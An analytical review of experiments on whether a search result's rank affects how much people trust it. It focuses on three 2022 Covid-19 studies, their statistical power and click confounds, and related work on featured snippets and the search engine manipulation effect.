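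Randomly assigning rank can show that rank changes the sponsor's rating, but not that the sponsor's rating then changes the information's rating. People who give one high rating may give high ratings to everything, or they may think well of a sponsor because its information seems right. The strong correlations between ratings of trust and accuracy in the later experiments show how closely people connect the two. Varying the sponsor helps with this problem, and Westerwick examined sponsorship as well as rank.

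Schultheiß and Lewandowski cite this work in *Misplaced trust?* and infer that users' trust in search engines influences how credible they find the results. Westerwick's finding is about rank, and trust in the engine is a plausible explanation for it. If that explanation is right, a high rank should help a sponsor more on a search engine people trust than on one they don't.

If rank works through the sponsor's reputation, it should also matter most for sponsors people don't already know. Someone who has relied on the food safety agency for years is unlikely to trust it less because it once appears at rank 8. She has no opinion of the recipe blogger yet, so the blogger has much more to gain from appearing first.

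## Three experiments that measured clicks and trust together

If a high rank makes a source seem more credible, people should trust an unfamiliar source more when it happens to come first in a shuffled list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in three online experiments in January, April and August 2022, with 3,196 participants in all. Each participant chose a result to click, then rated one or more results for trustworthiness while the results page was still in view.

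The researchers thought others had assumed, without testing it, that a higher rank makes a result more trusted. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* gives the example of a 2015 article on search engines and elections, in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson cited "In Google we trust" as showing that users "trust and choose higher-ranked results more". The pandemic was also a practical reason for the research. Macy was concerned that people looking for medical advice might wrongly take a result's rank as a sign of authority, Blackwood (2024) reports in *Most people trust accurate search results when the stakes are high*.

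### One participant's session

The participants lived in the US, spoke fluent English and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the first experiment, each participant saw three results pages in random order, all designed to look like Google's. Two were distractions about other topics. The third had a question about Covid-19 and ten plain links, without the panels that Google often adds. The software picked the question at random from three and shuffled the accurate results.

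The instructions tell the participant to click the result she would choose to find the answer, and she must click exactly one. She must also scroll to the bottom of the page before she can continue, so all ten results appear on her screen, though she may have decided after seeing only the first.

The same page then reappears with one result highlighted in red and the other nine greyed out. Below the list she sees the highlighted result again, with the question "How confident are you that the result is trustworthy?" and a scale from 1 to 5. She also rates its accuracy and relevance. The researchers showed the result in its original place as a subtle reminder of its rank. Haas and Unkel's participants rated results one at a time, without that reminder.

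At the end she answers optional questions about her age, gender, politics, support for vaccination and trust in the search engine. The researchers then tell her that she may have seen harmful false claims about Covid-19.

Unlike a click log, this procedure could record that the woman looking up cooked rice opened the recipe blog but believed the food safety agency.

### What changed between the experiments

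The researchers increased participants' uncertainty with each later experiment, in case people rely on rank only when they have little other information. They also changed how they collected the ratings.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2022) | January | April | August |
| Participants | 998 | 998 | 1,200 |
| Questions | Safety of Covid-19 vaccines for children | Same as Experiment 1 | Three questions on which medical sources disagreed |
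| Sources shown | The real ones, many of them well known | Unfamiliar websites | Unfamiliar websites |
| Results each person rated | Three | One | One |
| Unclicked results a person might rate | Those in the top five | Any of the ten | Any of the ten |
| What the trust question asked about | The result | The source of the information, with a definition of "trustworthy" | Same as Experiment 2 |
| Place of the false result, if any | Rank 1, 2 or 3 | Rank 1, 2 or 3 | Rank 3 |
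| Warning banner | None | None | None, or one of two |
| Average trust in accurate results | 3.41 | 2.81 | 2.55 |

For Experiment 2, the researchers kept the text of each result and replaced its source with one of 13 obscure websites. They had tested the websites on 66 other people, and for each site, at least 87.5% didn't definitely recognise it. The software paired websites with texts at random, so participants couldn't rely on a reputation they already knew.

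For Experiment 3, the researchers looked for Covid-19 questions with at least two conflicting answers on Google's first page, each backed by medical sources. They chose the three that divided people most in a pretest: whether animals can transmit the virus, whether wearing two masks helps, and how natural immunity compares with immunity from a vaccine. Nobody could yet say which answer was right, so "accurate" is a looser label here than in the first two experiments. It means that several medical sources supported the result's answer.

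Average trust in the accurate results fell by 0.6 points from the first experiment to the second, and by another 0.26 in the third. The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed the added uncertainty, but they warn against formally comparing the averages because each experiment sampled different people at a different time. The first drop could also have occurred because the trust question changed along with the sources.

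The researchers asked people to rate one result instead of three, because rating three might make them suspect that the study was about rank and answer accordingly. In Experiment 1, they had offered only unclicked results from the top five for rating, because people look mostly at those. The later experiments used the whole list, which gave a fuller test of whether trust falls with rank.

### Clicks fell with rank

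People clicked higher results more often in all three experiments. The table shows the main results for each experiment and for all three together. The second and third rows are in points on the five-point trust scale.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the odds of a click, per step down | 16% | 15% | 17% | 16% |
| Extra trust in accurate results people had clicked | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
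| Lower trust in false results than in accurate ones | 1.70 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Significant effect of rank on trust in accurate results | No | No | No | No |

Each step down the page multiplied the odds of a click by 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 0.85. The odds are the chance that a person clicks a result divided by the chance that she doesn't, so a result with an 18% chance has odds of 0.18 / 0.82, or 0.22. One place lower, the odds would be 0.18 and the chance about 16%. Nine places lower, at the bottom of the page, the chance would be about 4%.

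In Experiment 1, people clicked an accurate result 22% of the time when it was ranked first. If rank made no difference, the figure would be about 10%, so the top rank roughly doubled a result's chance of being clicked.

That is a much weaker effect than in most of the earlier studies. In Unkel and Haas's experiment, each step down multiplied the odds of a first click by 0.46, compared with 0.84 in the newer experiments. The newer design probably weakened the effect. Participants had to scroll past every result and choose only one to answer the question, which gave them more reason to compare results. Unkel and Haas's students could open as many as they liked. Even so, the effect was very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.0001 in each experiment), so the experiments could still test whether trust followed the same pattern as clicks.

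### Trust did not

Ratings of trustworthiness did not vary significantly with the rank of accurate results in any of the three experiments or in their combined data. This was true of both clicked and unclicked results, and it remained true when the researchers took account of whether the page contained a false result, where that result was, and whether the page carried a warning banner.

The researchers analysed clicked and unclicked results separately partly because of how they collected ratings in Experiment 1. Participants rated the result they clicked, at any rank, but rated unclicked results only from the top five. Suppose people always give 3.9 to a result they clicked and 3.2 to one they didn't, whatever its rank. Every rating at rank 8 comes from someone who clicked, so the average there is 3.9. If a quarter of the ratings at rank 2 come from people who clicked, the average there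 is 0.25 × 3.9 + 0.75 × 3.2, or about 3.4. The result at rank 8 would seem half a point more trusted only because everyone who rated it had clicked it. Analysing clicked and unclicked results separately removes this false trend, though it isn't a perfect remedy, because rank itself influences what people click.

The article gives *p* values above 0.05 and a graph for the relationship between rank and trust, but doesn't state the slopes. The points on the graph vary a fair amount. In Experiment 1, for example, people who clicked an accurate result at rank 3 rated it about 0.25 points above the average for clicked results. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point, the average of the 92 ratings at that rank has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so one such deviation among ten ranks is not surprising. A rank effect would also be unlikely to make trust highest at rank 3.

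Experiment 2 bears most directly on the idea that unknown sources gain the most from a high position. Participants hardly knew any of the websites, and the order was random, but they trusted the sources at the top no more than those lower down. This is hard to reconcile with a large effect of the kind Westerwick reported, in which a high search ranking made a website's sponsor more credible, though it doesn't rule out a small effect.

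In Experiments 1 and 2, some participants saw the results under the name of DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, instead of Google. The name made no difference to the findings. But this is a poor test of whether a high rank helps a source more on an engine people trust more, because participants trusted the two engines almost equally. In Experiment 1, 78% of those who saw Google's name said they trusted it, and 79% of those who saw DuckDuckGo's did.

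### People trusted what they had clicked

Participants rated accurate results they had clicked 0.69 points higher than accurate results they hadn't clicked. People click higher results more and trust clicked results more, but they don't trust higher results more. A simple example shows how all three can be true.

Suppose a page has only two results, from the food safety agency and the recipe blogger. Everyone rates the agency 4 and the blog 2, wherever they appear, and a coin toss decides which comes first. When the agency is first, 90% of people click it. When it is second, 50% do. Then:

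- **Clicks:** the result at rank 1 gets 90% of clicks when it is the agency and 50% when it is the blog, which averages 70%. Rank 2 gets 30%.
- **Trust in clicked results:** 70% of all clicks go to the agency, so clicked results average 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4, while unclicked ones average 2.6.
- **Trust by rank:** each source is first half the time, so both ranks average 3.0.

The experiments fit an account in which rank and trust both influence clicks but not each other. They can't confirm that trust influences clicks, because participants clicked before they rated the results and may have rated them to justify their choice. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried to limit this by not pointing out when the highlighted result was the one the participant had clicked, but people could presumably remember a choice they had made a minute earlier. The researchers considered asking for ratings of every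 result first, but thought participants might then feel obliged to click the one they had rated highest.

The pooled figure of 0.69 also gives Experiment 1 extra weight. Each participant in that experiment rated three results, so it supplied 2,994 of the roughly 5,200 ratings (58%) from less than a third of the participants. The gap in the other two experiments was about 0.6, so this makes little practical difference.

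### Convenience as the explanation

An earlier version of the study, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, suggested that people click high results because they know that rank reflects relevance. The researchers dropped that explanation in the published version, after finding no significant relationship between rank and relevance ratings in any experiment. Ratings of both trust and relevance were flat across ranks, which is consistent with people clicking high results for convenience, because they settle for a good-enough result (satisficing) and reading further takes effort.

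However, the argument for convenience relies on ruling out other explanations. None of the experiments varied the effort needed to reach or read a result, so none tested convenience itself. A version that put the ten results in a grid, as Kammerer and Gerjets did, or hid the lower results behind a button would show whether clicks change with effort while trust stays the same. Some people may also prefer the first item in any list, for reasons that have little to do with saving time.

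Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that there may be less need to worry about search engines reducing trust in an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by listing it low in the search results. Far fewer people would still open its page, however.

### False results

In each experiment, some participants saw a page where a false result replaced one of the top three accurate ones. For the first two experiments, the researchers took the false results from social media posts with extreme claims that the vaccines were unsafe, choosing those that people in a pretest most often identified as false. For the third, they wrote their own, with claims such as "Covid is a hoax".

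Only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked it (about 57 of 2,200). People also trusted false results much less than accurate ones, even at the top of the page. The gap in trust narrowed from 1.70 points in Experiment 1 to 0.73 in Experiment 3, mostly because trust in accurate results fell. Subtracting the gap from the average for accurate results gives an average of about 1.7 to 1.9 for false results in all three experiments, close to the bottom of the scale.

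A false result near the top didn't lower people's trust in the accurate results above it or directly below it. In Experiment 1, for example, accurate results that people hadn't clicked had an average trust rating of about 3.1 with or without a false result on the page. The false result also didn't make people less likely to click the accurate result directly below it. Williams-Ceci told Blackwood that this was hopeful evidence that people don't lose faith in everything else they see.

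The false results never appeared below rank 3, so the experiments can't show whether a false claim seems more believable at rank 1 than at rank 8. The finding that trust didn't vary with rank applies only to accurate results. For someone searching for medical information, the greater worry is that a high rank makes a false claim more believable. The experiments show only that it didn't help obvious falsehoods enough to make people trust them.

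### The warning banner

Experiment 3 also tested two notices at the top of the page. One was a copy of a notice that Google introduced in the US in June 2021 to tell people searching for breaking news and emerging topics that the results seem to be changing quickly, and that reliable sources can take time to add information. The researchers wrote the other, which kept the sentence about reliable sources but opened with a warning that the sources' reputations were unknown. A third of participants saw each notice, and a third saw neither.

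Google's notice made no difference to trust. The researchers' own notice lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. After allowing for other factors, the notices accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in ratings. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, call the drop in trust a small backfire effect, while Macy described the finding to Blackwood as "very alarming".

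It is unclear whether the same notice also reduces trust in false results. Trust in them fell, but very few people rated a false result in this experiment, with as few as 50 ratings in some groups, and the ratings had little room to drop. If the notice lowers trust in all results equally, it doesn't help people tell good sources from bad.

The finding may have little relevance to Google today. Robertson and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries from social media through Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. The notice about changing results appeared for two queries in each of the first two rounds and ten in the third. A different Google notice, warning that some results might not be reliable, is closer to the one that backfired. It appeared for 301 queries in the first round and none in the last, and they suspect that Google had discontinued it.

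For the question of rank, the banner is useful mainly as a check on the measurements. A single trust question with five possible answers detected a change of a quarter of a point, so the flat line for rank isn't simply the result of people always giving the same answer.

The banners may also have affected how much people relied on rank when clicking. Each step down lowered the odds of a click by 14% under the researchers' banner, 21% under Google's, and 17% with no banner. Only the difference between the two banners was statistically significant, and that result depended on the choice of analysis, so it is tentative. Neither banner made trust depend on rank. If people look for extra cues when they are unsure about sources, they didn't seem to use rank as one, even after a warning that nobody knew the sources' reputations.

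### Who took part, and what they searched for

Participants were younger, more liberal and more supportive of vaccination than Americans in general. In Experiment 1 their average age was 37, 66% leaned liberal and 26% conservative, and 85% supported vaccination. Williams-Ceci and colleagues point out that susceptibility to misinformation may be concentrated in a small group, which they did not specifically try to recruit. Someone who already doubts vaccines might believe a post about their dangers and trust the official sources below it less. The sample matters more for the finding about false results than for the finding about rank, since a shortcut such as "the top result is reliable" has no obvious connection with politics. But people less used to online studies, or to searching, might still use rank differently.

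The false claims were also deliberately blatant. Subtler claims, such as an exaggerated conclusion drawn from a real study, would be harder to spot, and people might then rely on other cues. The researchers say their findings about misinformation may not extend to such claims.

All the questions were about Covid-19, two years into the pandemic, when most people had probably formed opinions about vaccines and masks and knew which kinds of sources to expect. The researchers suggest that health searches may call for more deference to experts than searches about sport, shopping or lifestyle. Rank might matter more to someone choosing between two unfamiliar plumbers, who has fewer such expectations.

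Finally, participants answered someone else's question on a mock page and had nothing to lose from a poor choice. A search company could run a more realistic version by shuffling live results and asking a sample of users what they thought of the sources. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* says that such companies could provide the best evidence on these questions, though corporate research has its own problems.

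## What a flat trust rating can and cannot show

Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that higher-ranked results "are not more trusted". Their tests support a weaker claim, that any effect of rank on trust was too small for them to detect. The size of effect they could detect depends mainly on how many ratings they had and how they dealt with clicks.

### What "not significant" leaves open

For Experiment 1, the researchers recruited 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *f* = 0.1, which is conventionally considered small. With an effect that size, rank would explain about 1% of the variation in ratings.

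An effect of that size is larger than it sounds. The differences and test statistics reported for Experiments 2 and 3 imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If ratings are spread evenly over ten ranks, the ranks have a standard deviation of 2.87, so *f* = 0.1 corresponds to

0.1 × 1.1 / 2.87 = 0.038 points per rank

or about 0.34 points from the top of the page to the bottom. That is more than the quarter of a point by which the researchers' own warning banner lowered trust.

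An experiment with 80% power to detect a 0.34-point difference between top and bottom will miss a difference of that size one time in five. If the true difference were 0.17 points, the same experiment would detect it only about 29% of the time, and three such experiments would all miss it more than a third of the time. Three non-significant results are therefore good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a small one.

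Pooling the data helps because the three experiments together produced about 4,000 ratings of accurate results. Even without the slopes, we can estimate the width of their confidence intervals. Allowing for the uneven spread of ratings across ranks, the margin of error on the difference between rank 1 and rank 10 is about 0.13 points either way. This figure is rough because it treats all the ratings as independent, although participants in Experiment 1 gave three each.

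We know only that the difference was not significant, which puts the measured value between −0.13 and 0.13. The true value could be up to 0.13 higher or lower than that. So the pooled data rule out a boost of more than about 0.26 points for the top result, or more than about 0.13 if the measured difference was close to zero.

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how small an effect must be to ignore, then check whether the whole confidence interval is within that limit. Suppose they had chosen 0.2 points. The table shows three non-significant differences they might have measured.

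| Measured difference, top minus bottom | 95% confidence interval | Is the effect smaller than 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.13 | Yes |
| 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 | Yes |
| 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.25 | Can't tell |

Williams-Ceci and colleagues have put their data, code and detailed results in an online repository, so other researchers could calculate the real interval. It is too late to set the limit in advance, but those researchers could report the interval and let readers decide whether the remaining effects matter.

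The researchers also tested for a straight-line trend, which assumes that each step down the page lowers trust by the same amount. But people might give extra trust to whichever result comes first and treat the other nine alike. If the top result gained 0.2 points and the others gained nothing, a straight line fitted to the ten averages would fall by only 0.1 points from top to bottom. The trend test would probably miss this effect, while a direct comparison of rank 1 with all the other ranks would be much more likely to detect it.

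### Holding clicks fixed

In Experiment 1, the researchers analysed clicked and unclicked results separately to avoid a false trend. But rank and trust both affect what people click, so separating the results this way can distort the relationship between rank and trust.

Suppose rank has no effect on trust, and people trust half of the results both at rank 1 and at some lower rank. At rank 1, they click 30% of the results they trust and 10% of those they distrust. The table shows what a researcher would see in two cases. In case A, moving down the list halves both click rates. In case B, it reduces clicks on distrusted results much more, perhaps because people click a doubtful source at the top out of convenience but don't scroll down to find one.

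| | Clicks on trusted results | Clicks on distrusted results | Share of clicked results that people trust | Share of unclicked results that people trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| Lower rank, case A | 15% | 5% | 75% | 47% |
| Lower rank, case B | 15% | 2% | 88% | 46% |

In case A, the clicked results look equally trusted at both ranks, which is correct. In case B, the lower-ranked ones look more trusted, although they aren't, so a researcher who saw only the clicked results would conclude that a high rank reduces trust.

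The same distortion can hide a real effect. Suppose people trust 50% of results at rank 1 and 40% at the lower rank. Suppose also that at the lower rank they click 18% of the results they trust and 4% of the ones they don't. Of every 1,000 results there, people click 72 that they trust and 24 that they distrust. The trusted share is 75%, the same as at rank 1, so the 10-point drop in trust doesn't appear in the clicked results.

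The effect would still show up among the unclicked results, where the trusted share would fall from 44% to 36%. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found no significant slope in either group, which is important because an effect can fairly easily go undetected in one group, but there is a limit to how large an effect can go undetected in both.

### What the published figures imply together

The average trust in a result at a given rank combines ratings from people who clicked it and people who didn't. Even if neither group's ratings change with rank, the average can, because more people click at the top.

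In Experiment 1, people rated accurate results that they had clicked 0.71 points higher than ones they hadn't, which received about 3.1. They clicked an accurate result 22% of the time at rank 1. Each step down multiplied the odds of a click by 0.84, which gives about 5.5% at rank 10. If the ratings in both groups were perfectly flat, the averages would be:

- Rank 1: 0.22 × 3.81 + 0.78 × 3.10 = 3.26
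- Rank 10: 0.055 × 3.81 + 0.945 × 3.10 = 3.14

The top result would be about 0.12 points more trusted than the bottom one. Williams-Ceci and colleagues don't report this difference, which is inferred from the published figures and is probably a little too high. The click chances at ten ranks can't add up to more than 100%, but a curve that starts at 22% and falls at this rate adds up to about 124%. A curve that stays within the limit runs from 18% to 4%, which lowers the difference to 0.10. With that curve and the smaller gap of about 0.6 points between clicked and unclicked results in the later experiments, the difference would be 0.08.

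The meaning of a difference of about 0.1 depends on why people trusted the results they had clicked. Clicking may have raised their trust. Williams-Ceci and colleagues mention self-perception theory, the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people work out their own attitudes partly from what they have done. Someone who has just clicked the recipe blog might reason that she must have thought it was reliable. If clicking does raise trust in this way, rank would raise trust only by getting more people to click, and would not change the trust of people who looked at the result but didn't click it.

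People may instead have clicked the results they already trusted. In that case, if rank had no effect on trust, ratings within each group should be about 0.1 points higher further down the page. Perfectly flat ratings in both groups would therefore mean that rank had raised trust before anyone clicked. The table shows the same rise down the page for unclicked results in case A, where 44% were trusted at rank 1 and 47% lower down.

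The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because the margin of error is about 0.13 points and they would have to tell a slope of zero from a rise of 0.1. According to the preprint, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, participants in Experiment 1 always rated the result they had clicked before the two they hadn't. If people tend to give lower ratings to later items, this order would have widened the gap between clicked and unclicked results. The gap was nearly as large in the later experiments, where each person gave only one rating, so the order can't explain much of it.

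Reanalysing Experiments 2 and 3 could avoid the problem of holding clicks fixed, because unclicked results from any rank could come up for rating. But a simple average of the ratings at each rank would be misleading, because the researchers balanced the ratings to include enough clicked and unclicked results. If half of all ratings were of clicked results, these would make up about two thirds of the ratings at rank 1 and 29% of those at rank 10. The averages at those two ranks would then differ by about 0.22 points even if ratings did not vary with rank within either group. The analyst would have to weight the ratings to match how often people actually clicked at each rank.

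### Whether raters noticed rank

Rank can only affect trust if people notice it and think it means something, as in Fogg's theory of credibility cues. The researchers showed each result in its original position while participants rated it, but didn't report asking whether participants noticed the position. They cite the low ratings of false results and the drop in trust when sources became unfamiliar as evidence that their treatments worked, but neither is about rank.

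The clicks show that position influenced participants' choices. But a person who starts reading at the top can choose the second result without ever thinking about its rank. When she later rates the result at rank 8, she may be rereading its text in the copy below the list, next to the question, without thinking about its position.

If only some participants noticed the rank, the average would understate its effect on them. Suppose 40% noticed it and rated the top result 0.3 points higher than the bottom one. The average difference would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 points, which might well go undetected in the pooled data. This would matter most if people pay more attention to rank in their own searches than in a paid study.

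The average could also be flat because people interpret a high rank in opposite ways. If half the participants rated the top result 0.3 points higher and the other half 0.3 points lower, the standard deviation of ratings at rank 1 would rise only from 1.10 to about 1.14, which is hard to detect. To find such groups, researchers would have to ask people what they think a high rank means.

More obvious signals of prominence might have a larger effect. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) studied featured snippets, the boxed answers that a search engine puts above the ordinary results. They asked 96 people in the UK to rate the credibility of results about four medical treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag. On an 11-point scale, featured snippets averaged 7.8, while ordinary results at the top of the page averaged 6.49.

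Prominence alone can't explain the difference, because the text also differed. One language model chose text that directly answered the question for the featured snippets, and another summarised the pages behind the ordinary results. The wording mattered, since people rated featured snippets with incorrect answers 8.53 and those with correct answers 6.83. A fair test of the featured snippet box would show the same text with and without it.

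### Stronger cues on the same page

A searcher can judge the food safety agency by its name, the wording of the snippet and her own knowledge, so she may not need rank. Such strong cues could affect the experiments in two ways. They could make people ignore rank altogether, in which case the null result is correct for pages with these cues but may not apply to others. Or people could still give rank a little weight, and the differences between sources could make its effect harder to detect. Shuffling the results prevents the sources from creating a false effect of rank, but it doesn't remove the variation they add.

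Experiment 2 tested the first possibility by replacing well-known websites with obscure ones, and found no effect of rank. But with 1,000 ratings, a single experiment has a margin of error of at least 0.2 points on the difference between top and bottom results. Comparing two experiments is even less precise, so they could have missed a 0.2-point increase in the effect.

Experiment 2 also left the text of the results unchanged. The researchers had taken the accurate text from established medical websites, so an obscure source might have been paired with a careful summary of vaccine safety evidence. Trust ratings closely matched accuracy ratings, which suggests that participants relied heavily on whether the text sounded right. Rank might matter more if the text gave participants less to judge by, for example if all ten snippets promised fast, friendly service.

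We can't easily tell how much stronger these other cues are than rank. Bink and colleagues found that pages with credible sources averaged 7.67 and other pages 4.98, but they sorted the pages into the two groups by their average ratings, so the groups were bound to differ. The National Health Service was in the credible group and eBay in the other, as we would expect, but the gap might be due as much to the text as to the source's name. Randomly pairing sources with texts, as in Experiment 2, would separate the two effects.

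### Snippets and full pages

Participants in all three experiments judged results from their snippets, without opening the pages. The uncertainty that Kattenbeck and Elsweiler found in *Understanding credibility judgements for web search snippets* may make people more open to hints such as rank, but it also makes their ratings more erratic, so a small effect is harder to detect.

After someone opens a page, she has much more information and can no longer see the list, so rank might influence her less. It might also influence her more, if it sets a first impression that affects how she reads the page. Someone who opens the recipe blog thinking that Google recommends it might overlook the missing references. The flat ratings of snippets can't show which is true, and neither can the flat booking rates for hotels on Expedia, where customers have much more information to judge by.

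### Comparing the null result with Westerwick's

Westerwick reported that a high search ranking made a website's sponsor more credible, which in turn made the site's information more credible. Participants in Experiments 2 and 3 rated whether information came from a trustworthy source, which is close to rating the sponsor, so their flat ratings seem to contradict the first step in Westerwick's chain. The fact that an indirect effect can exist when the total effect is zero doesn't reconcile the findings, because both experiments measured trust in the source itself.

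The two studies' results could be consistent if rank has only a small effect. Westerwick's main experiment had 574 participants. If it compared two equal groups, one shown a high rank and the other a low rank, the measured gap between them had to be at least 0.16 standard deviations to be statistically significant. That would be about 0.18 points on Williams-Ceci and colleagues' scale.

Suppose the true difference is 0.15 points. An experiment like Westerwick's would find a significant effect just over a third of the time, and would then overstate it, because only measured gaps above 0.18 points would be significant. The pooled data from the three later experiments would miss the same effect just over a third of the time. So with moderate luck, a small effect could produce both a significant result in Westerwick's experiment and none in the later pooled data.

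The studies also differed in other ways that might matter:

- **Participants.** *Misplaced trust?* describes Westerwick's study as an online survey of students. The later participants had average ages of 36 to 40.
- **Date.** Almost a decade separates the two sets of findings, and people may have learned more about advertising and search engine optimisation in that time.
- **Other cues.** Westerwick varied the design of the website as well as its sponsor and rank. The later participants saw ten short entries in an identical format, with ten texts to compare.

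None of these differences clearly predicts an effect in one study but not the other. I give more weight to the later experiments because they had many more participants and preregistered analyses, and found no significant effect on trust three times. Rank did affect the same participants' clicks as expected, so the shuffled lists influenced behaviour. Together, the studies suggest that a high rank adds at most about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale to trust in an accurate result, and quite possibly nothing.

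### A better experiment

A clearer test would shuffle the results, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did. Researchers could also rotate them so that each appears equally often at every rank, as Unkel and Haas did in their study of clicks. The software would then randomly pick one result for each participant to rate, regardless of what she clicked. The ratings at each rank would represent everyone who saw a result there, so the researchers could average them without holding clicks fixed.

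Asking each person to rate all ten results takes far fewer participants than asking each for a single rating, but it can introduce two problems that single ratings avoid. Bink and colleagues got 3,840 ratings from 96 people this way, nearly as many as Williams-Ceci and colleagues got for accurate results from more than 3,000 people. However, people who rate a whole page probably start at the top and work down, so any drift in their ratings would look like an effect of rank. Bink and colleagues also describe an anchoring bias, in which people judge later results against their impression of the first.

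Half of the participants would rate a result before clicking anything, and the other half would click first. The table shows the average ratings that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | People who rate first | People who click first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rank nor clicking affects trust | Same at every rank | Same at every rank |
| Clicking raises trust | Same at every rank | About 0.1 points higher at the top |
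| Rank raises trust directly | Higher at the top | Higher at the top |

Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take thousands of people. A quicker way to test whether clicking raises trust is to let the people who rate first go on to click a result. With 2,500 people, about 250 would click the result they had already rated. If they had rated it about 0.6 points higher than the others rated theirs, they must have trusted it more before they clicked. If there were no gap, the gap in the earlier experiments was probably rationalisation. People might still feel obliged to click a result they had just rated highly, but less so than if they had rated all ten.

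The researchers would also have to decide, before collecting any data, how large a difference in trust ratings between the top and bottom ranks they would still call negligible. If they set the limit at 0.2 points and rank really has no effect, they would need about 2,500 ratings, spread evenly over the ten ranks, to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is negligible. With a limit of 0.1 points, they would need about 10,000. Both figures assume the usual equivalence test, which uses a 90% confidence interval.

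The researchers could save money by asking only about the results at ranks 1 and 10, which would cut the 2,500 to about 1,000. People would still see the whole page. But the researchers couldn't tell whether trust falls steadily or drops after the first result. Asking about rank 2 as well would help with that.

After rating the result, participants would say where in the list they thought it had been and what they thought the order meant. Asking earlier would draw their attention to rank. If most people couldn't remember the position, a flat trust rating would mean that rank is easy to overlook, at least on a page like this one. If they remembered it and thought a higher position meant better quality, but still rated the results alike, that would be much stronger evidence that they don't use rank to decide what to believe.

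## Whether rank changes opinions without changing trust

A searcher can change her mind about an issue without trusting the top-ranked sources any more than before. The flat trust ratings in the 2022 experiments therefore don't show whether the order of results affects what people believe. To find out, researchers have asked people for their opinions before and after they use a results page that lists one side's pages first.

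### The search engine manipulation effect

In a 2015 article, Epstein and Robertson reported five experiments of this kind with 4,556 undecided voters. They called the change in voting preferences the "search engine manipulation effect". Epstein (2023) attached the article to testimony for a US Senate committee.

The first three experiments each had 102 participants in San Diego, who chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Few Americans knew much about either. Participants read short biographies, rated the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and answered the same questions again. Everyone got the same 30 real web pages, six to a results page. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, another saw the reverse, and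 a control group saw them in an order that favoured neither candidate.

Epstein and Robertson measured the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the candidate favoured by the search results they saw. It was 48%, 63% and 37% in three San Diego experiments, and 37% in an online repeat with 2,100 Americans. It was 10.6% in India, where 2,150 voters chose among three candidates they knew well during the 2014 election.

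In the online experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people shown a biased list supported the candidate their list favoured before searching, and 961 did afterwards. Support rose from 50% to 69%. The extra 260 supporters equal 37% of the original 701, but only 19% of everyone who saw a biased list.

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that the measure adds up the shifts towards rival candidates, although a biased search engine would favour only one of them. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig recalculates the Indian result as a shift of 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. Zweig also traces the article's headline figure of "20% or more" to the same experiment. By Zweig's account, the researchers calculated it after excluding 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, which inflates the effect.

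The original measure is still meaningful when two candidates have equal support, because each person who switches moves a vote from one to the other. A change from 50–50 to 69–31 therefore creates a lead of about 37 points. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is also convincing by itself. After searching, 70% of the people whose list favoured Gillard chose her, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of those whose list favoured Abbott.

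### Trust in the candidate, not the page

The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the candidates, but did not ask them to rate the web pages or their publishers. In the online experiment, people whose list favoured Abbott rated their trust in him 1.3 points higher on a 10-point scale, relative to the control group, and their trust in Gillard 1.2 points lower. Someone who has just read five articles praising Abbott could well trust him more without thinking those articles more reliable than the ones further down.

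Epstein and Robertson suspected that faith in the search engine contributed to the effect. Of the 1,400 people online who saw a biased list, 120 noticed the bias. Those 120 moved towards the favoured candidate by 45%, against 36% for the rest. The researchers suggested that people may trust the ordering so much that they take the bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. But the margin of error for the 120 runs from 32% to 58%, so the difference may be due to chance.

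In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the procedure with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. The number of people who chose the favoured side rose by 25% for whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 31% for fracking, and 18% for whether people are born gay. Among everyone shown a biased list, the share choosing that side rose by about 13, 15 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Participants' trust in the favoured viewpoint also rose by 0.75 to 1.02 points out of 10, though this is again trust in a position rather than in a source.

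Epstein and Li attribute the effect to conditioning. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn that high results are "truer and more valid". If so, people should rate a page as more trustworthy at rank 1 than at rank 8, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues found no significant evidence of this. Conditioning might instead teach people to look at high results without changing how they judge them.

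Epstein's own research group did the replication with data it collected in March 2016, so it is weaker support than a new experiment by other researchers would be. But other groups have also found that biased search results change opinions on subjects such as medical treatments and vaccination.

### The same number of pages on each side

In all these experiments, order also affected how much people read from each side. Participants spent most of their time on the first results page, where nearly all the results favoured one candidate. They may have changed their minds because they read mostly one side, or because they gave more weight to whatever came first.

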